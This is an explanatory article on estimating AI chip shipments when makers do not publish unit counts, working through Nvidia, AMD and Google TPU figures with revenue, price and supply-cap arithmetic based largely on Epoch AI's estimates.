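# Estimating how many AI chips are shipped when companies do not report unit counts

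## What is being counted, and what companies disclose

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or sold mainly for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Google makes Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon makes Trainium, and AMD, Huawei and a number of smaller firms make competing products. The world's capacity for AI work depends heavily on how many of these chips exist and how fast each one is, yet most makers do not publish unit counts. Listed companies report revenue every quarter and occasionally give a unit count, usually rounded, in a keynote speech or an earnings call.

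The main public attempt to estimate chip sales from outside the companies is a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It gives quarterly estimates, by chip model, for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and later for most of the others. The dataset omits consumer graphics cards and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI thinks the makers it leaves out probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

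### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip begins as part of a silicon wafer. A contract manufacturer, usually the Taiwanese firm TSMC, prints the circuits and cuts the wafer into dies, the separate pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Memory makers produce stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then joins one or more logic dies and several HBM stacks in a single package, using a process called CoWoS. The package is the finished chip. Server makers put packages on boards and build the boards into servers with ordinary processors (CPUs), power supplies and network gear. The buyer installs the servers in a data centre, often a whole rack at a time.

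The company with its name on the chip does only part of this work. Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU and leaves the physical design and the orders at TSMC to Broadcom, an American chip company. Nvidia sells some of its GPUs inside complete servers, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build servers around the rest. The work can also be spread across several states. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, cites a Reuters report that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Arizona, while the servers are assembled in Texas and the networking equipment comes from California. Each hand-over leaves evidence that helps in counting chips, such as wafers at TSMC, memory stacks, a supplier's revenue or a building full of racks, and each kind of evidence dates from a different point in the chip's life.

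### What a unit can be

"Unit" may refer to almost any object along that chain. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which began shipping in late 2024, has two logic dies in each package. The later Blackwell chip, the B300, also has eight HBM stacks holding 288 gigabytes, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Nvidia usually pairs two packages with one CPU and calls the combination a superchip; in the next generation, Rubin, the pair sits on one motherboard. An NVL72 rack, the most common way to buy Blackwell, holds 36 such pairs, or 72 packages. Some buyers choose servers with eight packages instead.

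CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told a Washington conference in October 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Small print on his slide read "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". Nvidia had begun to count each die as a GPU, so the six million GPUs were three million packages, as Epoch AI points out. Analysts ordinarily mean packages when they refer to chips or units. SemiAnalysis had predicted that the new convention would be "a constant point of clarification".

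Huang used both conventions in the same talk, which also distorts comparisons between generations. He compared six million Blackwell GPUs with four million of the previous generation, Hopper, whose packages hold a single logic die. That is a 50% increase by his count, but in packages it is a drop from four million to three million (though Hopper had been on sale for much longer). The mixed count distorts prices too. Huang expected $500 billion from 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026, or $25,000 each, the same as his $100 billion for four million Hoppers. Per package, the newer figure is $50,000.

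Three million packages would fill 375,000 eight-GPU servers or about 41,700 NVL72 racks. Mistaking the six million figure for packages would double the estimates of racks, electricity use and computing power. Nvidia has sometimes counted in racks as well. It said that by April 2025 its largest customers were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week, or close to 72,000 packages (144,000 GPUs by the newer convention).

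### Produced, shipped, sold, installed, in use

A chip count also depends on whether chips are counted when they are made or when they are sold. Cambricon is unusual in publishing both figures. According to Epoch AI, its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold, across all product lines. The report also gives growth rates of about 410% for production and 202% for sales, which imply that Cambricon made roughly 25,000 units and sold roughly 39,000 in 2024. It therefore sold about 14,000 more units than it made in 2024, and made about 10,000 more than it sold in 2025.

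Shipment means delivery to the buyer, and outsiders usually date it by when the seller books the revenue, which becomes public only later. At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had started shipping Rubin chips, although its latest accounts, which ran to July, contained no Rubin sales. The next accounts, for the quarter to 25 October, included nearly $20 billion of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia's fiscal quarters also end about a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI converts them by assuming a constant rate of sales within each quarter. Spoken figures are even less precise about dates. CRN took the six million Blackwells to be shipments "so far this year", whereas Sun (2025), in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, took them to cover the past four quarters.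 Only Sun's reading includes the first Blackwell shipments, in late 2024.

Chips must be installed after delivery, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia booking a sale and a developer being able to use the chips. Company statements can leave it unclear whether chips have been delivered or installed. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed", which could mean delivered or running. Epoch AI treats the number as deliveries up to the end of 2025, but says it might be off by about 10%.

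How long a chip takes to start doing productive work is harder to say. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, notes that Microsoft had its first rack of GB200s (the superchip version of Blackwell) running in October 2024, and that OpenAI released its first model trained on such racks in December 2025 or February 2026, depending on whether partial training counts. He concludes that a new chip needs about a year to start earning money. That is probably too long as a general rule, since those were the earliest racks, and a rack can answer users' queries well before anyone finishes training a new model on it. Nvidia claims that its largest customers brought Rubin systems into production in about one month, twice as fast as Blackwell, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim, and "production" can be interpreted in different ways.

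Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online. The evidence varies by maker, however, and its TPU figures are closer to the number Broadcom has manufactured. Epoch AI keeps separate datasets on who owns chips and who uses them, and launched the one on use with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### H100-equivalents

Adding up packages of different makes gives a number with little meaning, because a fast chip may do ten times the work of a slow one. The usual remedy is to express every chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI defines the measure, H100e, by peak speed on paper:

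H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The other ratios below come from dividing H100e by units in the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

| Chip | Maker | H100e per chip |
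| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 (slowed version for China) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
| TPU v5p | Google | 0.46 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 |
| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |

Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can change comparisons considerably. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimated about 416,000 TPU v5e chips and 34,000 MI300Xs, a twelvefold difference in units, but the two totals differed by less than a factor of two in H100e. Unit counts and computing power can also grow at different rates from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, up 65% from the previous quarter, and their computing power at 2 million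 H100e, double the previous quarter's.

Eight bits is the width of the numbers the chip multiplies, and it is a choice. Epoch AI prefers 8-bit because developers now use it widely both for running models and, at the major laboratories, for training them. For most chips the choice hardly matters, since halving the width roughly doubles the speed on every chip alike. Where it does matter, the effect can be large. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has a reported speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes it 0.26 of an H100. Its reported 16-bit speed is 345 trillion. If the H100 runs at half speed in 16-bit, the ratio becomes 0.35, and the 110,000 or so Siyuan 590s that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 turn from 29,000 H100e into 39,000. (The two speeds come from different reports, so some of the discrepancy may be bad data.)

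H100e also ignores memory, software and the links between chips. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where raw arithmetic is typically the bottleneck. It may be quite inaccurate for running AI agents. Using an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

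### What each maker publishes

Nvidia discloses more than its competitors, but the breakdown it gives changes. For the quarter to October 2025, it split its data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion into $43.0 billion for compute and $8.2 billion for networking, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. For the same quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports a split by customer, with $60.1 billion from hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and $47.5 billion from all other data-centre customers. This split is less useful for counting chips because neither part separates GPUs from cables and switches.

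Broadcom also combines different products in its AI semiconductor revenue, which includes networking products and several customers' chips. That revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to the investor site TIKR (2026). CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company began shipping a new Google chip, the TPU 8i, and OpenAI's first chip during that quarter, so Google's share of the total is now harder to isolate. The table below otherwise follows the disclosures that Epoch AI collected for its estimates.

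| Maker | What it publishes in money | What it has said about units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Data-centre revenue every quarter; occasional revenue by chip generation | 4 million Hopper packages and 6 million Blackwell dies by October 2025, China excluded |
| AMD | Data-centre revenue every quarter, with AI chips and CPUs together; a remark that AI chips passed $5 billion in 2024 | No regular count |
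| Broadcom, for Google | AI semiconductor revenue every quarter; remarks that custom AI chips make up roughly 65–70% of it | None for TPUs, from Broadcom or Google |
| Amazon | No regular Trainium revenue; occasional growth rates | 1.4 million Trainium2 "landed", February 2026 |
| Huawei | Nothing that Epoch AI uses | Nothing that Epoch AI uses; its counts come from outside analysts |
| Cambricon | Revenue by segment, almost all of it from data-centre chips | Units produced and sold each year, all products together |
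| Microsoft | Nothing specific to its Maia chips that Epoch AI uses | Very little |
| Meta | About $987 million of spending with Broadcom in 2024 | "Hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips deployed, March 2026 |

Meta has an entry in the money column because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, which obliged Meta to disclose the business between the two companies. Meta's remark about units also needs care, since most of the chips it covers are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

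### Estimates and ceilings

One of the two ways analysts estimate unit sales from such limited disclosures is to divide a chip's revenue by its average selling price. Where the price is unknown, as with TPUs, they can estimate it from the cost of making the chip and the supplier's profit margin. These estimates can be too high or too low. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

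The other way starts from supply. Most AI chips need the same scarce inputs, and Epoch AI tracks how much of the world's advanced logic, HBM and CoWoS packaging goes to each of four large designers. If a chip needs a known amount of an input, the total supply of that input caps the number of chips. A B300 takes eight HBM stacks, so eight million stacks are enough for at most a million B300s, and fewer if some stacks went to other chips or stayed in inventory. This cap can rule out estimates that are too high, but an estimate below it may still be badly wrong.

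A supply ceiling also differs from the top of a confidence interval, because the true number cannot exceed the ceiling if the capacity figure behind it is right. Epoch AI's interval for H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024 runs from about 580,000 to 797,000, with a one-in-twenty chance that the true number was higher. In practice, the capacity figure is often an analyst's estimate too, and a ceiling for one company also requires a guess about that company's share of the supply, so the result is itself an estimate. Other figures give a floor, such as the "over 1.4 million" that Amazon's executives reported on the earnings call, or the number of chips that an observer can locate in known data centres.

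## From reported revenue to units: Nvidia and AMD

For most of the period since 2022 Nvidia has sold several AI chips at once, at prices from about $12,000 to more than $40,000. Dividing its revenue by one price therefore gives a poor unit count. Analysts do the division separately for each model and add up the results:

units of model i = hardware revenue × revenue share of model i ÷ average selling price of model i

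A chip's average selling price (ASP) is its revenue divided by the number sold, so dividing its revenue by its ASP gives the number sold by definition. The difficulty is in estimating the inputs. When a company's revenue is split among several chips, each chip's share must be a share of revenue, not of units. Suppose a maker earns $10 billion, half from a $10,000 chip and half from a $40,000 chip. It sold 500,000 of the first and 125,000 of the second, or 625,000 in all. An analyst who took "half" to mean half the units would divide $10 billion by an average price of $25,000 and get 400,000.

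### Removing revenue that does not come from chips

Nvidia's Data Center revenue has two large parts, compute and networking. When Epoch AI counts chips, it leaves out networking, which covers the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips to each other. The table shows how much compute has contributed. The figures up to October 2025 come from Epoch AI's compilation of Nvidia's accounts. The 2026 figures come from Nvidia's release for the quarter to April 2026, which gives that quarter's split and the growth rates needed to calculate the previous quarter's.

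| Period | Data Center revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0B | $11.3B | 75% (assumed by Epoch AI) |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5B | $38.9B | 82% |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3B | $102.3B | 89% |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4B | $111.0B | 84% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $62.3B | about $51.2B | 82% |
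| February to April 2026 | $75.2B | $60.4B | 80% |

Nvidia's compute revenue also includes its cloud service, DGX Cloud, and its AI software, which together brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of compute revenue. Leaving out the cloud revenue should miss few chips, because DGX Cloud mostly runs on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and rents back.

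### Splitting the rest by generation

Nvidia does not regularly publish revenue by chip, but its executives discuss it on earnings calls. They put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and at "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue in the next quarter. From similar remarks, Epoch AI estimates that the B300 made up about half of Blackwell revenue by July 2025 and two-thirds by October. Nvidia was vaguer about earlier transitions between chip generations. In early 2023 it said only that H100 revenue was already "much higher" than that of its predecessor, the A100.

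Epoch AI uses China's share of sales to estimate revenue from the chips that Nvidia made specially for China. China accounted for 19% of data-centre revenue while Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 there, so Epoch AI assigns those two chips a share of about 20%. It assigns the H20 about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025.

Epoch AI counts the H200 with the H100 and the B100 with the B200 because Nvidia does not report them separately. It also assumes there were no sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU. Any L40 revenue is therefore counted as H100 revenue, although one analyst forecast only $2 to $3 billion of it for 2023.

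### Choosing a price

The last flagship AI product for which Nvidia published a list price may have been the DGX A100, an eight-GPU server that cost $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per GPU. Since then, analysts have had to collect prices from sources that often don't specify what the price covers. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts estimated the H100's price at $25,000 to $40,000, without saying whether that meant a bare GPU or a share of a server. Six months later, the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after a price cut. Epoch AI collected public listings of H100 servers, which came to about $35,000 per GPU with no clear trend over time. Those prices include the rest of the server and probably a reseller's margin, so they are a poor guide to what a company pays when it buys 100,000 GPUs.

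Executives' remarks are better evidence, though they are rounded. Huang's figures of $100 billion for four million Hoppers imply an average price of $25,000. But Epoch AI's own estimates of Hopper revenue add up to about $126 billion, which would put the average closer to $30,000 if the unit count is right. Epoch AI therefore raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025, so Huang's unit figure is no longer a fully independent check on the Hopper estimate.

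Production costs can help estimate the price difference between models. The H200 has about 60 gigabytes more memory than the H100. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, that adds roughly $1,000 to the cost of making it. If Nvidia keeps a gross margin of 75%, the cost is a quarter of the price, so the extra memory would raise the price by about $4,000. By the same reasoning, the B300, which has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, would sell for roughly $6,000 more. This assumes that Nvidia earns its usual margin on added memory, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

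| Chip | Epoch AI's price range | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | CNBC's figure of about $10,000 in 2023, plus an allowance for servers |
| H100, H200 in 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | Analyst estimates during a shortage |
| H100, H200 in 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | Reports in the low to mid $20,000s, adjusted upwards |
| H100, H200 in 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | SemiAnalysis's estimate of $190,000 for an eight-GPU server, adjusted upwards |
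| H800 | $25,000–35,000 | Reuters's report of about $280,000 for an eight-GPU server |
| H20 in 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | Reuters's reports of $12,000 to $15,000 per card, and of a million units for over $12 billion |
| GB200, per GPU | $33,000–42,000 | Analyst estimates of rack prices, less networking |
| GB300, per GPU | $38,000–49,000 | GB200 range plus 10–20% |

### Why whole servers inflate revenue per chip

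When Nvidia sells a complete server, it books revenue for the CPUs, memory, chassis and power supplies as well as the GPUs, and most of that revenue counts as compute. When Nvidia sells only the GPUs and Dell builds the server, Dell books the revenue for the other parts. Nvidia's revenue per GPU is therefore higher when it sells complete servers, even if the GPU price is the same.

In 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, and that the complete server cost about $270,000, or $34,000 per GPU. If Nvidia earned $1 billion entirely from complete servers, it would have sold about 29,000 GPUs. An analyst who divided the same revenue by the price of the GPU alone would estimate almost 42,000.

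The actual error is smaller because Nvidia sells most of its GPUs without a complete server. One 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own H100 servers at 20% of its data-centre revenue. By SemiAnalysis's figures, parts other than GPUs account for a little over a quarter of a server's price, so they would make up about 5% or 6% of data-centre revenue. Some of that is networking, which the calculation has already removed. Epoch AI makes its price ranges wide enough to include the rest instead of subtracting it.

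For Blackwell, the price has to be adjusted down rather than up, because the best evidence is the price of a whole NVL72 rack. SemiAnalysis estimates $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a GB200 rack, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, and HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Both estimates include networking equipment that Nvidia books separately and, for racks that other firms assemble, parts that Nvidia never sold. Dividing compute revenue by these per-GPU figures would therefore undercount the chips. The price of a B200 alone is less certain. Huang said in March 2024 that it would cost "30, 40 thousand dollars", and Epoch AI's estimate of its production cost implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at margins of 75% to 80%. After weighing these figures, Epoch AI chose $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU for the GB200 and then extended the range at both ends, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

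The GB300 price range rests on similar evidence. HSBC estimates that a GB300 rack costs about 15% more than a GB200 rack. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million per rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU, but it buys far fewer AI chips than the hyperscalers.

### A quarter with good disclosure

The quarter to October 2025 is a good test of the arithmetic because Nvidia disclosed nearly everything the formula needs. Constellation Research reported compute revenue of $43.0 billion. According to VectorShift's notes on the earnings call, Hopper revenue was about $2 billion and H20 sales were only about $50 million. If 3% of compute revenue was software and cloud, hardware brought in $41.7 billion, and subtracting Hopper leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell.

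Two-thirds of the Blackwell revenue, $26.5 billion, came from the B300. At $43,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's range, that is about 616,000 packages. The remaining $13.2 billion, at $37,000 each, is about 358,000 B200s. The $2 billion of Hopper revenue, at $26,000 each, adds 77,000, for a total of about 1.05 million packages. Nvidia gave direct guidance for every input here except the prices and the small deduction for software and cloud.

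### What Nvidia stopped reporting in May 2026

In May 2026, Nvidia began splitting its Data Center revenue by customer into Hyperscale and ACIE, which stands for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. It also combined gaming, professional graphics, cars and a small "other" category into a single segment, Edge Computing. Huang told analysts that he wanted them to understand the business better.

Nvidia's new reporting categories did not change the data centre total. In Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026), the old and new figures overlap for eight quarters, and Edge Computing equals the sum of the four former segments. AI chips are harder to count, however, because compute and networking are no longer the standard breakdown of Data Center revenue. Nvidia's table of the new categories goes back nine quarters and has no line for either.

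When Nvidia changed its reporting, it gave the old split between compute and networking once more. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, introduced the figures on the *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) with the words "for your models". It is less clear whether Nvidia has continued to publish them. Tom's Hardware's report on the October 2026 quarter and AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the call, give only the split by customer. If Nvidia still separates compute from networking, the figures should be in Kress's written commentary or in the quarterly filing to the US securities regulator (Form 10-Q), and an analyst should check both before estimating them.

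Nvidia reports a segment called "Compute & Networking", which brought in $106 billion in the October 2026 quarter. Analysts can't use it in place of a compute revenue figure because it combines compute and networking, which they need to separate. The segment is also defined slightly differently from Data Center, which was $1.6 billion larger that quarter.

An analyst could use the new split by customer to apply a different price to each group, but this would probably change unit estimates little, because hyperscalers don't seem to pay much less than others. SemiAnalysis's range for GB200 racks runs from $3.2 million for hyperscalers to $3.5 million for neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. At those prices, the rise in Hyperscale's share of data-centre revenue from 50% to 56% between April and October 2026 would lower the average price by only about half a percent. Nvidia's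 management also said in November that all customers receive the same pricing.

### The quarter to 25 October 2026

Nvidia reported Data Center revenue of $107.6 billion for this quarter. It also disclosed nearly $20 billion of Rubin revenue and, according to AlphaSense, $2.4 billion from licensed sales of Hopper chips to China. All other inputs to the calculation are assumptions.

The first step is to subtract networking from data-centre revenue. Networking's share was 16.0% in the October 2025 quarter and about 17.6% and 19.7% in the next two quarters. At that rate of increase, it would have reached about 23% by October 2026. The central estimate is 22%, which allows for a slight slowdown, and the range is 19% to 25%. The second step is to subtract software and cloud, which make up 1% to 5% of compute revenue.

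Revenue from standalone CPUs is a newer deduction. The price per GPU already covers the CPUs in superchips, but Nvidia now also sells its Vera CPU separately, and that revenue includes no GPUs. In May, Kress expected nearly $20 billion of "total CPU revenue" for the year, or almost $5 billion per quarter on average. She did not say how much of this was standalone, and the total may include the CPUs in superchips. The central case deducts $3 billion, with limits of $1 billion and $6 billion.

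The $20 billion of Rubin revenue probably includes networking, because Nvidia attributed it to the Rubin "platform", which Kress described in May as seven chips spread over five kinds of rack. The central and high cases therefore remove the same share for networking as they do from the rest of Data Center revenue, while the low case treats all $20 billion as compute.

Epoch AI's estimates don't include a price for Rubin, but the last change of generation gives a rough one. The GB200 costs about 1.3 times as much as a 2024 Hopper, based on the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, and applying the same ratio to the GB300 gives about $57,000. The central case uses $55,000, with limits of $45,000 and $70,000. For Blackwell, the calculation treats every chip as a GB300 and uses Epoch AI's range. That range dates from 2025, but it may still be about right, because Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia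 has been absorbing higher costs to keep to the prices it had already agreed.

| | Low count | Central | High count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center revenue | $107.6B | $107.6B | $107.6B |
| Networking share | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Compute revenue | $80.7B | $83.9B | $87.2B |
| Software and cloud, share of compute | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Standalone CPUs | $6B | $3B | $1B |
| Revenue left for GPUs | $70.7B | $78.4B | $85.3B |
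| Rubin revenue | $20.0B | $15.6B | $16.2B |
| Rubin price | $70,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| Rubin packages | 286,000 | 284,000 | 360,000 |
| Hopper revenue (China) | $2.4B | $2.4B | $2.4B |
| Hopper price | $30,000 | $26,000 | $22,000 |
| Hopper packages | 80,000 | 92,000 | 109,000 |
| Blackwell revenue | $48.3B | $60.4B | $66.7B |
| Blackwell price | $49,000 | $43,000 | $38,000 |
| Blackwell packages | 985,000 | 1,405,000 | 1,755,000 |
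| All packages | 1.35 million | 1.78 million | 2.22 million |

The central estimate is 1.78 million packages, or about 3.5 million GPUs under Nvidia's newer convention of counting dies. The low and high columns assume that every input is off in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. Epoch AI avoids this problem with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and records the spread of results. That method would give a narrower range here, but its accuracy would still depend on the input ranges.

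Changing one input at a time, while leaving the others at their central values, shows which matters most.

| Input | Range | Change in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackwell price | $49,000 to $38,000 | −172,000 to +185,000 |
| Networking share | 25% to 19% | −70,000 to +70,000 |
| Standalone CPUs | $6B to $1B | −70,000 to +47,000 |
| Rubin price | $70,000 to $45,000 | −61,000 to +63,000 |
| Software and cloud | 5% to 1% | −39,000 to +39,000 |
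| Hopper price | $30,000 to $22,000 | −12,000 to +17,000 |

The estimate is more than twice as sensitive to the Blackwell price as to any other input, because that price converts about three-quarters of the GPU revenue into units. The Rubin price is a much weaker guess, but it affected only a fifth of the revenue this quarter. As Rubin replaces Blackwell, its price will become the main source of error unless better evidence becomes available. Whether Rubin's $20 billion includes networking matters much less. If none of it is networking, the central total falls by about 22,000 units, because the extra Rubins nearly offset the lost Blackwells.

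Revenue growth is a bad proxy for unit growth. Data-centre revenue was 110% higher this quarter than a year earlier, but the central unit estimate was only about 70% higher, rising from 1.05 million to 1.78 million. Networking took a larger share of the revenue, the average chip became more expensive, and CPUs accounted for some of the rest. The size of the gap depends on the assumptions above.

### CPU sales and the new prices in fiscal 2028

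Mistaking standalone CPU revenue for GPU revenue makes estimates of GPU shipments too high. Each billion dollars misclassified this way leads to an overcount of about 23,000 Blackwells. Nvidia expects its total CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, which starts at the end of January 2027. Since it also expects company revenue to grow by about 75%, CPUs may remain close to 5% of the total, but revenue from standalone CPUs could grow much faster than revenue from those in superchips. Nvidia announced on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business would deploy two million more GPUs, along with Vera CPUs, "some integrated with Rubin, others stand-alone". Without separate revenue figures for the standalone CPUs, outsiders can only guess how much to deduct.

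Nvidia also plans to revise its prices in fiscal 2028 to recover some of its higher component costs, but it has not said by how much or for which products. Its gross margin forecasts, 71% to 72% for the quarter to January 2027 and 72% to 73% for the following year, give a rough idea of the increase. At the midpoints of these ranges, production costs fall from 28.5% of revenue to 27.5%. With the same product mix, this would require a price increase of about 4% if costs per chip stayed the same and about 14% if they rose by another 10%. These are company-wide margins, so the increase for any one chip could be quite different.

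An analyst who kept using the old price after a 14% increase would overestimate the number of chips by 14%. The change may also be hard to date, because Nvidia has been honouring old prices on existing orders. If Nvidia keeps doing this, shipments at old and new prices will overlap for some time.

Rental rates don't help much in estimating the average selling price (ASP). Nvidia's management said in November that the cost of renting a B300 had risen by more than 60% since its introduction, and customers had renewed some Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price. Over the same period, Nvidia was selling new chips at prices it had agreed earlier. Rental rates reflect the current scarcity of computing power, so an ASP estimated from them would have been much too high.

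### AMD

AMD's data-centre revenue combines sales of its AI GPUs (Instinct) and its server CPUs (EPYC), so an analyst must estimate the GPU revenue before dividing it by an average price per chip to get units.

For 2024, Epoch AI relies on two remarks. AMD said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that quarterly revenue from the MI300 series exceeded $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter. First-quarter revenue must therefore have been below $1 billion, so if the second quarter was only slightly above it, revenue in the last two quarters must have totaled more than about $3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that Instinct's share of the segment rose steadily through the year, so its split between the third and fourth quarters is interpolated.

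| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Instinct share | Instinct revenue | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2024 | $2.34B | about 30% | about $0.7B | Assumed growth path |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83B | about 36% | just over $1B | Su's remark |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55B | about 42% | about $1.5B | Interpolation |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86B | about 47% | about $1.8B | Interpolation |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67B | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7B | Estimate |
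| Q2 2025 | $3.24B | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3B | Estimate |
| Q3 2025 | $4.34B | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4B | Estimate |

Epoch AI has no comparable anchor for 2025, so its ranges are wide. It lowers the share in the first half of the year because US export controls stopped sales of the MI308, a chip for China, and led to an $800 million charge, and because demand for the new MI325X was weak. It raises the share in the third quarter, when AMD began selling the MI350 series in volume. The third-quarter estimate is still uncertain, and Epoch AI gives it as 35–50% in one place and 40–53% in another.

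AMD's prices are also less certain than Nvidia's. For the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip of 2024, Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000, and Citi analysts estimated that Microsoft paid about $10,000. The range for the MI325X is $10,000 to $20,000, because weak demand probably led to discounts for large buyers. The newer MI350X is estimated at $22,000 to $25,000 and the MI355X at $25,000 to $30,000. The MI300A estimate of $6,000 to $7,500 comes from dividing the cost of El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, by the number of chips in it.

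A cheap chip can distort a unit count estimated from revenue. El Capitan's 44,500 MI300As account for only about $0.3 billion of the $5 billion that AMD earned from Instinct in 2024. If the other $4.7 billion all came from MI300Xs, AMD sold between 313,000 and 470,000 of them, depending on the price. El Capitan's chips would then be about 9% to 12% of the units but only about 6% of the revenue.

In the third quarter of 2025 the mix of products became the larger problem. Epoch AI estimates that the MI350 series quickly took the majority of Instinct revenue, which could mean 60% or 90%. Suppose revenue was $2.05 billion, the middle of the range, and prices were $25,000 for the new chips and $14,000 for the old ones. A 60% share gives about 49,000 new chips and 59,000 old ones, for a total of 108,000. A 90% share gives about 74,000 and 15,000, for a total of 88,000 (the parts don't sum exactly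 because of rounding). Including the uncertainty about revenue widens the range to between 73,000 and 126,000 chips, without allowing for any error in the prices.

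## From a supplier's revenue and production cost to units: Google's TPUs

Google uses many of its TPUs itself and rents others out through its cloud business, so its accounts contain no TPU sales figure that could be divided by a price to estimate units. But Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, and its spending on them is part of Broadcom's quarterly sales.

Broadcom does not publish the price of a TPU either, so analysts work it out from the production cost and Broadcom's gross margin:

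price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The margin is a share of the price, not of the cost. An analyst who simply added 60% to the cost would get $1,600 and overestimate the number of chips by more than half. The whole calculation is:

units = Broadcom's AI revenue × custom-chip share × TPU share × (1 − gross margin) ÷ production cost

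### Separating TPUs from Broadcom's other AI revenue

Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking, so Epoch AI counts only the 65% to 70% that Broadcom's executives attribute to custom accelerators, which they call XPUs. Broadcom's AI revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion from XPUs. Subtracting Meta's disclosed spending of $987 million leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

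For fiscal 2025, a 65% share of about $20 billion gives $13 billion in XPU revenue. Epoch AI estimated Google's part of this in several ways. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% that year, and if its spending with Broadcom rose as fast, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. If Google accounted for 90% of XPU revenue, its part was about $12 billion. Other analysts' models gave $11 billion to $13 billion. The top of these ranges must be too high, because it leaves nothing for Broadcom's other XPU customers, and Broadcom had three XPU customers at the time, according to AllMind AI's *AVGO Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Capital spending is also weak evidence, since it includes buildings and Nvidia GPUs as well as TPUs.

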